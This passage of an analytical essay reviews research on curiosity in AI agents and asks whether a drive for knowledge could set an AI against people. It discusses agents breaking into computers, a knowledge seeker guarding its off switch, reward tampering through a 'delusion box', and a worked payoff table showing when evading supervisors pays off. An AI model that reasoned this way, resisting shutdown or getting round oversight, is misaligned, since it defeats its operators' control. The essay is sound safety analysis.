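In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions where agents were likely to come across them. They used three sets of tasks: Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) and AppWorld (everyday chores, such as managing email, in simulated apps). On the first two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, agents could get it through an extra command, whose help page said it would return the complete solution to the task.

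| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it followed the solution up |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Command A Reasoning with extra training on terminal tasks. A model counts as following up a solution if it issues any command that refers to it, such as one that reads or runs the file. On AppWorld, the description of the command appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts, and the model used the command in 0.5%.

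The models were able to use the solutions. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to look for the file and run it, it did so in 95% of attempts and solved 82% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 56% when the file was there but the model had no such instruction. Even asking the agent, when it found the solution, whether anything it had seen might be relevant made it more likely to follow up, raising the share of attempts in which it did so from 37% to 53%.

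More reasoning also helped. gpt-oss-120b followed up the Terminal-Bench solution in 11% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. This was partly because it saw the file more often at the highest setting, but even among attempts in which it saw the file, the share that followed it up rose from 18% to 46%. The 37% comes from a prompt that told the agent to investigate every file it found, and with a plain prompt the figure was 23%.

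Giving the agent more tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, adding a dedicated file editor to the command line lowered the share of attempts in which the agent followed up on the solution from 17% to 11% in one set-up and from 16% to 8% in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing without looking around first. The editor also made the agent better at the tasks, so their claim that the configurations that maximise curiosity perform best is true of their prompts but not of the editor.

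### Did the interest carry over?

To study the effect of training, Engländer and colleagues trained copies of Command A Reasoning on different kinds of tasks. The copies learned by imitating successful attempts, which is similar to outcome training but not the same.

AppWorld's tasks are roughly a narrow subset of the kinds in Terminal-Bench. A copy trained only on AppWorld solved 44% of AppWorld tasks on a single attempt, while a copy trained on the broader terminal tasks solved 35%. But given ten attempts at each task, the narrowly trained copy followed up the planted solution at least once on only 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the broadly trained copy. The broadly trained copy also solved slightly more tasks within ten attempts, 69% against about 66%. Narrow training seems to have taught the model a reliable routine but made it less likely to try other things.

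A copy trained on software repair followed up the solution in 21% of SWE-Bench attempts, compared with 15% for the copy trained on terminal tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the software-repair copy did so in 48% of attempts and the terminal copy in 50%. These results are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that curiosity does not transfer across domains. They don't include the model's results before its extra training, so we can't tell whether training in one domain raised or lowered curiosity in the other. The SWE-Bench figures also come from a single training run. PAPRIKA, which trained a model to gather information in text games, did find some transfer.

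The researchers tried three more kinds of training meant to make agents respond to the unexpected, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared halfway through a task. None raised the share of solutions that agents followed up on.

### Inattention or good manners?

The results may be weak evidence about the best current systems. All three models are well behind the frontier of December 2026, and the effect of reasoning effort suggests that stronger models would notice more. But greater ability doesn't guarantee this. GLM-4.7 solves 63% of SWE-Bench tasks unaided, compared with 46% for gpt-oss-120b, but was less likely to follow up a solution it had seen. The information in a solution is less valuable to an agent that can do the repair itself.

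The agents may also have passed over the solution because developers try to stop models from cheating on tests, and a file called "solution" looks a lot like an answer key. To check, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what each agent wrote in the three turns after it saw the solution. No agent wrote anything that GLM-4.7 classed as suspicion of a trap, and in at most 5% of cases the agent wrote that it preferred its own approach. Usually the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on.

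Written reasoning is imperfect evidence here, because a model could have learned to leave answer keys alone without writing about it. Better evidence comes from a version that put the solution in a file called README, the usual name for a project's introductory notes. The agent couldn't know that the file was an answer key until it had opened it, yet it followed up on the file in 37.5% of attempts, almost exactly as often as on the file called "solution". A learned reluctance to use answer keys can't explain that result, but it might explain more of the result on AppWorld, where the help page described what the command would do.

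This problem will probably get worse as developers train models harder not to cheat, since a model could then notice every planted answer and still fail the test. Test designers could avoid the problem by planting something an honest worker would use, such as a maintainer's note about the cause of a bug.

These experiments measure instrumental curiosity, because the planted information was extremely useful, but they are also some evidence against a strong terminal drive in these models. An agent that wanted to know things for their own sake would have had an additional reason to open an unexplained file, which took only one command. In one variant, the file was encrypted and a second file explained how to decrypt it. Agents referred to the encrypted file in only 20% of attempts, and solved fewer tasks than when no solution was planted. An agent eager to know the contents should have pursued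 the file more often.

### Five requirements for a curious agent

Amayuelas and colleagues treat these results as a symptom of how language-model agents work. They say an agent should count as curious only if it meets four requirements:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
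4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

A fifth requirement applies to open-ended curiosity, in which the agent also decides for itself what is worth investigating.

An agent studying a new material could think of many hypotheses, test them in any order, and add the failures to its context. Amayuelas and colleagues call this stochastic exploration. A curious agent would instead work out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, run the experiment whose result would best distinguish between the hypotheses, and use that result to choose the next experiment.

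They conclude that few current agents meet the requirements in any meaningful sense. Reflexion stores reflections on past failures and Voyager builds up a library of skills, but neither checks its predictions against what happens, so neither can choose actions that would improve those predictions. The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve search enormous spaces of ideas or programs, but people set the problem and the measure of success. The researchers are more cautious about ordinary language models, whose workings are hidden in their weights, and say only that nobody has demonstrated that one is curious.

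The hardest case is learning within the context window. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, but its predictions often get better as its context fills with observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could meet the first two requirements. They argue that it fails the third because the agent acts to complete its task, not to improve its predictions. They argue that it also fails the fourth because the improvement disappears when the context is cleared.

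Neither failure looks permanent. The small network in the eleven-arm experiment had fixed weights during testing and still gave up immediate reward for an informative pull, although it did so for the sake of later reward. An agent that writes notes to a file can carry what it learned into a new context. Amayuelas and colleagues agree that a system with a memory could qualify. They propose testing whether its predictions stay accurate after a reset that keeps the notes and get worse after one that also deletes them.

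Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, asked whether this kind of learning could supply a curiosity reward. They used a sequence model with fixed weights to judge how useful each observation was. The model predicts the rest of the episode twice, once with the observation in its context and once with the observation hidden. The reward is

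Σ [log p(later observation, with this one visible) − log p(later observation, with this one hidden)]

where the sum runs over all the later observations. A separate policy learns to choose actions that earn this reward.

They proved that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions equals the information gain in every environment. We can see why with a lift that takes an agent to one of two floors at random and stays there for the next step. An agent that already knows this rule learns nothing about how the world works by seeing which floor it is on. But seeing the floor makes the next observation predictable, so the formula still gives a reward of 1 bit.

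The difficulty goes away when the result of an action doesn't depend on what came before, as in a series of separate laboratory experiments. In that case, the reward approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer, and policies trained on this reward explored optimally in controlled tests. So fixed weights don't rule out curiosity, at least when designers build the rest of the system to support it.

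These requirements are a better test of whether an agent investigates well than of whether it could be dangerous. Steinhardt's physics model has fixed weights and keeps the facts it accumulates in its context, so it might well fail the fourth requirement and still break into computers to find more.

### Agents with nothing to do

A terminal drive should be easiest to see when an agent has no task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in a simulated household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. They told the agents to explore freely for up to 100 steps, then measured what share of a hidden list of places, objects and possible actions each agent discovered.

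| Model | Average share discovered |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% |
| The same model after training on task success | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% |
| The same model after training on task success | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% |

Training on task success made both small models explore less. In the laboratory, Qwen2.5-7B took an average of 63 steps before this training and 7 afterwards. We would expect the models to explore more if the training had given them a general preference for gaining information. They may simply have become worse at following an unfamiliar instruction, but either way this is some of the most direct evidence against premise 4, at least for small models. Claude Opus 4.5 explored very thoroughly, which shows that it is good at exploring when asked.

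We learn more from an agent's own choices when nobody suggests exploring. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes a small agent that was allowed to set its own tasks. It didn't look through the files around it unless its prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. Left to itself, it wrote a calculator, a password generator and a program for checking prime numbers, all common exercises in the text that language models learn from.

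In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six larger models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The models could store notes and message a human operator. Some of what they did looks a lot like curiosity. In one run, OpenAI's o3 set out to build a knowledge base, studied how ants find food, invented a new search algorithm based on this, and looked for errors in its own code. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to predict its own next action, got it wrong, and described the failure as fascinating.

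But the prompt told the agents that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so it is hard to call this spontaneous curiosity. The runs are more useful as evidence about whether agents seek influence. None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session ended, as an agent with a strong drive for influence might have done. However, they had few opportunities to seek influence in ten cycles with a notebook and a patient operator.

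Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) used a fairer prompt in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They told 20 models that they had free time and could do whatever they liked, and gave them a command line and web access for up to ten turns. GPT 5.4 tended to read astronomy news. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred to draw mathematical patterns, such as the Mandelbrot set. More capable models used their tools more and covered more topics in a session.

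Terminal curiosity could lead a model to read about astronomy when it has no task, but a model might also do this because it took the prompt as a request to act like someone with free time. The models gave up nothing to read the news, so we can't tell whether they wanted it, or how much.

### Giving something up to learn

The test of useless information requires an agent to give something up for knowledge that can't help it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest. In its potion-brewing game, the player picks one of six potions on each of 144 turns, guesses the recipe, and finds out whether it worked. Repeating a known recipe succeeds every time, so trying to learn a new one usually means giving up a success. The researchers offered no reward for learning recipes and didn't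 mention that a test would follow.

The 175 people who played tended to try one potion after another. They brewed the right potion on 40% of turns and scored 64% on the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they found a recipe that worked and kept using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Encouraging GPT-5 to reason step by step barely changed which potions it chose.

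Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, learned nearly all the recipes, although nothing in the instructions rewarded it for this. It is the only model in these studies that could plausibly pass the test. But it may have guessed that the knowledge would be useful later, since psychology experiments often end with a test and it has presumably read about many of them. It also cycled repeatedly through the potions, as people did, and the researchers suggest that it was practising recipes it had already found. Such practice makes sense for someone expecting a test, but offers very little to someone who only wants to find things out.

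This would be a much better experiment if the model were told, truthfully, that no test would follow and that only successful potions counted. If the model still gave up successes to learn the remaining recipes, instrumental curiosity would be a poor explanation.

### What models prefer to work on

Wang and colleagues also ran experiments in which each model had to begin the task it picked, so its choices had consequences. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Models were more likely to pick the short version when the job was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger for more capable models.

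In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly preferred questions about the kinds of abstract subjects they write about when free to choose a topic, followed by requests to explain a concept. They avoided ethical judgements and requests for product recommendations.

None of this is a preference for learning, because a model that explains a concept uses what it already knows and learns nothing new. According to Wang and colleagues, the developer's own system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, both from 2026, report preferences on only five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. A model could score high on any of these without caring about information.

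The dislike of tedium is still relevant because Kokotajlo's forecast groups an aversion to repetition with a curiosity drive among possible goals. Wang and colleagues think many of the preferences they found are emergent, since developers had no obvious reason to train them and, in the case of tedium, had good commercial reasons not to. But people complain about dull work in much of the text that models learn from. The researchers had no access to models that had only been pretrained, so they couldn't tell which preferences were already present after pretraining.

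Their method could easily become a test of curiosity. Suppose a model can choose between sorting a list of 10 words and sorting a list of 20 words that comes with the answer to an unrelated riddle. If it regularly chooses the longer list, it is doing extra work that it normally avoids, and the number of extra words it will accept measures how strongly it prefers to get the answer. Offering a string of random digits instead of the answer would show whether it is merely responding to surprise.

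Even a model that passed such a test might have got its curiosity from character training, in which developers teach a model to behave like a particular kind of assistant. If they want an inquisitive assistant, they may reward replies that sound interested, and the model may learn to act interested in other ways. Szeider's experiment makes this plausible. All three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy, while all six runs of GPT-5 and o3 started projects. Models from different developers learn from broadly similar text, so such a sharp contrast probably comes partly from later training.

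A model that gave up reward to learn useless facts would have a real drive for knowledge, whatever had caused it. But if the cause was character training, the model wouldn't support the claim that training on task outcomes produces such a drive.

Studying models' internal activity may eventually help show whether they are curious. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in the internal activity of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. When researchers shift the activity along this direction, the choice changes. This suggests that a network can develop something that works like an internal evaluation of its options. If useless information also raised the activity in this direction, that would be better evidence that the model likes such information than anything it writes about its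 own curiosity.

### Break-ins without curiosity

An agent that breaks into computers may be pursuing an assigned task rather than acting out of interest in what is inside them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

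The behaviour resembles the break-ins in Steinhardt's physics story, but these models broke in simply because that was their task. If anything, they showed too little curiosity about the signs that something was wrong.

### Curiosity that developers add

Some developers want more curiosity than ordinary training provides, and the simplest way to get it is to prompt for it. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, prompt a language model to test its assumptions before planning. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot arm always lands slightly away from where the model sends it. With this prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash made a few trial movements, worked out the error and succeeded in 80% of attempts, while other planning methods succeeded in at most 6%.

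Testing assumptions can also waste effort. When GPT-4o had to rearrange several stacks of blocks with some of the starting information hidden, it succeeded in 26% of attempts with the prompt and 50% with the best alternative.

Other developers put curiosity into the reward. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, or CDE, a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues that Amayuelas and colleagues discuss, pays a language model a bonus based on the perplexity of its own answers. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model found the words it wrote:

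perplexity = 2^(average surprise per word fragment, in bits)

The perplexity is 2 if the model gave each fragment a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gave each one a probability of 1/10. The bonus therefore encourages answers that are unusual for that model, which stops it from settling too early on one way of solving a problem.

Amayuelas and colleagues say that methods like these broaden a model's search and help it escape dead ends. They object to the name, because the bonus depends only on what the model writes and not on how the world responds. Their objection seems right. A strange but wrong answer can have the same perplexity as an original and correct one, so only the task reward can separate them.

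Ye and colleagues reward agents for discovering what their surroundings contain. In some training attempts, the agent earns reward for completing a task. In others it has no task, and its reward is the share of entries on a hidden list that it finds, so finding 13 of 20 earns 0.65. The algorithm compares several attempts in the same environment and strengthens the behaviour in those that found more than average. Training included five task attempts for every exploration attempt.

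The table shows average task success in the three simulated worlds when agents started immediately and when they could explore and take notes first.

| Model and training | Starting immediately | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, task reward only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task and exploration rewards | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, task reward only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, task and exploration rewards | 77.2% | 79.5% |

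Agents trained only on tasks did slightly worse on average when given the chance to explore first. Agents trained with the exploration reward did better when they could explore first, and they also outperformed the task-only agents when both started the task immediately. Even training with the exploration reward alone raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 23% to 49%.

Some of the new behaviour spread from exploration to tasks. In failed task attempts, 1.0% of actions were information-seeking for agents trained on tasks alone, compared with 7.5% for agents that had also been rewarded for exploring. The second group repeated themselves far less and recovered from errors more often. Premise 4 describes this kind of spread, but here a reward for exploring caused it, and the information was probably useful. Ye and colleagues didn't test whether the agents would keep exploring when it could only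 slow them down.

The hidden list protects this reward from the noisy-TV problem, because a screen of static earns nothing unless someone has put it on the list. But someone has to write the list, which is feasible in a simulated kitchen and much harder on the open web.

Research agents need a reward that works when nobody knows what there is to find. AutoDiscovery, which Amayuelas and colleagues also describe, rewards Bayesian surprise, the same change in beliefs that information-gain bonuses reward. A language model states how strongly it believes a hypothesis, runs an experiment on real data, and then states its belief again. The system searches a branching tree of hypotheses and favours branches where beliefs have changed a lot.

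Using the standard formula for a hypothesis that is either true or false:

| Belief before | Belief after | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.02 bits |
| 50% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 2.54 bits |

The system thus receives the largest reward when it overturns a belief the model held with high confidence. An important discovery can do this, but so can a botched analysis that leads the model to abandon a sound belief. The reward's reliability therefore depends on the quality of the experiments and of the model's judgement of them.

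Amayuelas and colleagues consider AutoDiscovery one of the systems closest to real curiosity because its next step depends on what it expects to learn. It chooses its own questions, though only about datasets that people supply. They also praise WorldLLM, in which a language model keeps a list of written hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it acts. Its designers tried several curiosity rewards, and plain prediction error worked best. Learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate, which also limited its use in earlier agents.

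How developers can remove a system's added curiosity depends on which part of the system holds it. In AutoDiscovery, the reward guides a search program wrapped around the language model, so developers can remove the curiosity by switching off the search. CDE and the exploration reward change the model's weights, so if these rewards leave the model with a taste for novelty, developers have no separate program to switch off.

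## Whether an AI that wants knowledge would endanger people

Suppose an AI comes to want knowledge for its own sake, either through outcome training or because its developers rewarded curiosity. The takeover argument still depends on its fifth premise, that this desire is strong and long-range enough to set the AI against people. The easiest case to analyse is an agent that wants only knowledge.

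### An agent with no other goal

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical agent whose only goal is to gain information about its environment. It is a variation on AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate and assigns higher probabilities to those with shorter programs. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward.

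Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, kept AIXI's way of learning but dropped the reward. The resulting agent needs no teacher, and its goal is simply to explore its whole world in the best possible way. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give it the score

−ρ

where ρ is the total initial probability of all the environments that still fit what the agent has seen. The agent plans to make this score as high as possible at some distant time, which means ruling out as many environments as it can.

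Suppose there are eight equally likely environments, and the agent can press one of two buttons. The first button lights a lamp in one of the eight, so pressing it leaves an average ρ of 7/8 × 7/8 + 1/8 × 1/8 = 0.78. The second lights the lamp in four of them, which always leaves ρ at 0.5. The agent presses the second button, as a sensible experimenter would.

This works only in a world without randomness. Otherwise, ρ becomes the probability the agent assigned to everything it has observed, which falls with every frame of static even when the static rules nothing out. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau admitted that the 2011 agent might watch a detuned television forever. Viteri and colleagues proved that a step-by-step version of the same score makes an agent choose the display over the report about the alarm.

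*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed this by making information gain the goal. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) explains that this helps because an observation can be improbable either when the agent doesn't know which environment it is in or when the environment is noisy, and information gain counts only the first kind of improbability. Offered one toss of either coin from the earlier example, the 2011 agent would choose the coin it knows is fair, while the 2013 agent would choose the one it is unsure about.

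Orseau and colleagues proved that the newer agent learns to predict the results even of actions it never takes. AIXI generally doesn't, because it has no reason to investigate an action that it expects to be worse. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that for a knowledge-seeking agent with a limited lifetime, a program can get as close as we like to the best policy by repeatedly revising its answer, but we can't tell when the answer is good enough. So these agents are useful for working out what a desire for knowledge implies, but nobody could build one exactly.

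The 2013 agent also avoids inescapable traps. Orseau describes one where every observation is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that wanted only to predict well might enter it, since its predictions would then be perfect. A knowledge seeker gives the trap no value because there is nothing left to learn there.

For the agent, being switched off permanently is much like falling into a trap. A knowledge seeker that understood this would have a reason to keep people away from its off switch, and its goal gives no weight to what those people want. The proofs that the agent pursues knowledge well do not establish that it is safe.

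### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked what different agents would do if they could falsify their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program, which can replace what the agent is about to see with any other observation. The box stands for shortcuts that a capable agent might find in reality, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

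A reward maximizer would tell the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It may not be sure at first that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau show that it will use the box at the latest when its probability that there is one exceeds

1 / (2 − r)

where r is the average reward it expects without the box. An agent that otherwise expects 0.5 per step will use the box by the time it is 67% sure. At 0.9 per step it might wait until it is 91% sure, since it has less to gain.

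Two other agents also use the box to cheat. One wants to reach a goal and judges its success by its observations, so it has the box show it that the goal is complete. The other wants to predict its observations, so it has the box show it something monotonous. Both stop observing the real world as a result.

The knowledge seeker gains little from the box. In the interview, Orseau explains that an agent can't create new knowledge for itself by manipulating what it sees, because it already knows what it will put there. If it programs the box to display a page of invented physics, it learns nothing by reading the page, so it has to look at the world behind the box to learn more.

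Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments and give full proofs only where they could find them. They argue that the knowledge seeker won't use the delusion box *consistently*. This argument is about the original version of the agent, which a source of noise could still distract.

They then allowed the environment to change the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. Once a reward maximizer has set its reward to 1, the only remaining risk to it is a change to its code. Under some simplifying conditions, its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent that wants only to survive. The knowledge seeker also tries to survive, but it has to keep learning as well.

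Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the most suitable design for an artificial general intelligence, since it does what its designers intended. That is an advantage if the designers chose the right goal, but it also makes the agent harder to satisfy. People could give a reward maximizer all the reward it can register using very few resources, although it might still want to protect its supply. Only real discoveries would satisfy a knowledge seeker, and some of those take far more resources.

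### Exploring until something breaks

A curious agent can also do harm by accident. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption and proved a rather bleak theorem about agents that explore enough to be sure of finding the best policy. It has two conditions:

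- **Asymptotic optimality.** Whatever computable environment the agent is in, it eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position.
- **No heaven.** In the real environment, no course of action leads to rewards that stay close to the maximum forever.

If both hold, then any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible, roughly, when nothing the agent can do from then on has any real chance of causing it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A person who can't get hold of anything dangerous, not even a pen, has also lost many ordinary abilities.

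The proof works because the agent can never safely stop trying things. Suppose it has pressed a suspicious button 20 times, with bad results, and decides never to press it again. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which the 21st press brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that never presses the button again would do badly in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of presses. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 presses is about 37%, and 1,000 presses about 0.004%.

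One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tried it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

The theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's history of actions and observations, so we could also apply it to a disaster for people. Such a disaster would eventually happen unless the agent had become unable to cause it.

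However, no trained system is likely to be asymptotically optimal. An agent that maximises expected reward can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with a safe action that always earns 0.5 and another that earns nothing at first but may begin to earn 1 at some unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, it is about 99% sure that the action will never work. Another try would then give an expected score of at most 0.46, so it stops.

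The theorem also doesn't directly cover knowledge-seeking agents, because it is about agents that seek reward. A pure knowledge seeker that knows a button might kill it takes into account everything that dying would stop it from learning. It may therefore be more careful with itself than an asymptotically optimal agent, but that gives it no reason to be careful with anyone else.

### Would people be interesting enough to keep?

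People might still be safe from a knowledge seeker if it wanted to study them. Elon Musk has made this argument since at least April 2023, when he announced an AI called TruthGPT that would try to understand the universe. Emma Roth of The Verge reported that he thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of the universe. Musk's AI company, xAI, then adopted understanding the universe as its mission.

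Musk defended the idea at more length in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that an AI has to exist to understand anything, so it should want intelligence to spread and last. If it is curious about everything, it should also want to see what becomes of humanity. Musk likes Mars but finds it rather boring compared with Earth, because it is mostly rocks. In his view, getting rid of people would give the AI only a tiny increase in its supply of robots or solar cells, with many of the robots identical, while losing it all the information that humanity could still provide.

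The best part of this argument is that an AI that could build freely in space would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, since the planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Musk described these outcomes as probabilities rather than certainties, and said that people won't control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

But leaving people alone would be a small sacrifice for the AI only after it has expanded into space. Before then, people own the computers it runs on and can switch it off, so it would gain much more than a few solar cells by taking power away from them.

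Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, pointed out that people are also trying to understand the universe, and they haven't helped chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them. This is a fair answer if the question is only whether some humans would survive, but people have still taken much of the chimpanzees' habitat and used chimpanzees in laboratory experiments.

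Patel also asked why people would be the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk answered that humans are more interesting than rocks, and that variety matters as well as numbers. But an AI that values variety could, as Patel suggested, design a million kinds of robot, and it might learn more from them than from another century of human history. Curiosity would protect people only if the AI found them more interesting than every other use of the same space and energy.

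Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the first curiosity rewards, has a similar view. He expects artificial scientists to be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, at least as long as they don't fully understand both. He also expects them to move into space, where most of the resources are. This view fits his theory of curiosity well, because an agent rewarded for learning progress will study whatever it can still get better at predicting. But the same theory implies that the fascination would end once the AI stopped making progress, and people would then need some other protection.

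Nate Soares replies to such arguments that keeping humans around isn't the most effective or efficient way to satisfy curiosity. One reason to agree is that a random sample of 10,000 people is usually enough to estimate the share of people with some trait to within one percentage point. Studying all eight billion would remove the remaining error, but that is a small gain for 800,000 times as many subjects. An AI could also record people in detail and study simulations of them.

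An AI that wants knowledge would have some reason to keep a society running, because some things, such as how a whole civilisation develops, can't be learned from a sample of isolated people. But scientists usually learn more by changing conditions than by watching, so the AI might prefer a hundred small societies, each with a different famine or plague. Human researchers avoid experiments like these, even when the results would be fascinating, because they care about the subjects or because rules forbid them.

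The blogger Scott Alexander made this point about Musk's plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He observed that scientists are very curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. He also doubted that developers know how to give an AI a particular goal, including curiosity. If they did, they could presumably make it care about people directly, which would be much safer than hoping it keeps finding people interesting.

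Musk doesn't seem to rely on curiosity alone. On the podcast, he said he would tell xAI's model, Grok, to remember to expand human consciousness. In an interview that aired in October 2026, he said that people may lose control of AI and that it may see people as people see chimpanzees, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report. In another interview, from 1 December, he proposed a different goal: he would like a superintelligent AI to guard humanity, and he suggested that it could maximise the total freedom of action of all people, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese edition of the conversation.

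This goal is closer to empowerment than to curiosity, but the influence belongs to people instead of the AI. It answers the worry that an AI might cage people or experiment on them much better than the argument that people are interesting. It would still need a careful definition, because an AI could increase people's total freedom by giving some people much more and others less. If an AI needs this goal to be safe, curiosity alone does not make it safe.

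### One drive among several

A real AI that wanted knowledge would probably want other things too, and would work under some supervision. Whether its desire for knowledge led to conflict with people would then depend on how much it could gain by misbehaving.

Suppose an agent can learn 10 units of new information a day with the computers it has permission to use. It could instead spend five days breaking into other people's computers, learning nothing in that time, and then learn 100 units a day. There is a 50% chance that its operators catch it during the break-in and shut it down permanently. Over T days, it would learn 10T units by using only the permitted computers, and an average of 0.5 × 100 × (T − 5) units by breaking in.

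| Days available | Units learned with permission | Average units learned by breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 7 | 70 | 100 |
| 30 | 300 | 1,250 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 14,750 |

An agent that cares only about the next six days has no reason to break in, which is one reason to worry less about drives that last only as long as a short task. The same drive is much more dangerous in an agent that plans for months, even if that agent wants knowledge no more strongly on any given day.

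Better supervision can remove the incentive to break in. If the operators catch at least 90% of break-ins, the agent does better by behaving well, no matter how long it has. Ring and Orseau similarly expect that the threat of death would make a knowledge seeker more timid, and they argue that an agent that wants only to survive will stop exploring in some environments. But an agent with a long horizon has a reason to get rid of its supervisors. Reducing its chance of being caught from 90% to 10% would make breaking in nine times as rewarding.

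The agent may also have values that compete with its curiosity. Suppose it dislikes breaking the law as much as losing 1,000 units of information. With 30 days available, breaking in gains it only 950 units on average, so it doesn't break in. With 300 days, the gain is 11,750 units, so it does. Curiosity will outweigh any fixed dislike if the drive is unlimited and the agent has enough time. A firm refusal to break in, whatever the benefit, would be more reliable.

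All these figures assume that there is always more to learn. If only 200 units of information were available, an agent with 30 days could learn everything with permission in 20 days. Breaking in would give it an average of only 100 units, because it might be caught. The theoretical agents face a similar limit. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent with finite initial uncertainty can gain only a finite amount of information. For instance, an agent choosing between a million equally likely explanations can expect to gain at most about 20 bits in total.

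How soon a real AI would run out of things to learn depends on what it is curious about. An AI that wants to know how a particular program works may be satisfied in an afternoon. Learning the general laws of physics might take far longer, but there may be a limited number of them. An AI that wanted to know every detail of the world, including everyone's private messages and the position of every grain of sand, would never finish.

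An AI that ran out of easy knowledge could also want more resources before it became content. Once it had read everything it was allowed to read, the next discovery might require a particle accelerator or, as in Steinhardt's physics story, thousands of stolen computers. The resources needed to learn more matter as much as the amount left to learn. If each discovery takes more resources than the last, an AI with only a mild interest in knowledge will stop early, while one that cares about little else will keep looking for more resources.

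An AI that wants knowledge is therefore most worrying when its drive is strong and has no natural end, it plans far ahead, and it needs resources that people control. Removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce the danger. None of them follows from curiosity alone, and training on short tasks with strict limits would give an AI little practice at pursuing knowledge over months. The risk is harder to dismiss for agents that work for long periods with much freedom, especially on research, where there is always another question.

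### Letting someone else explore

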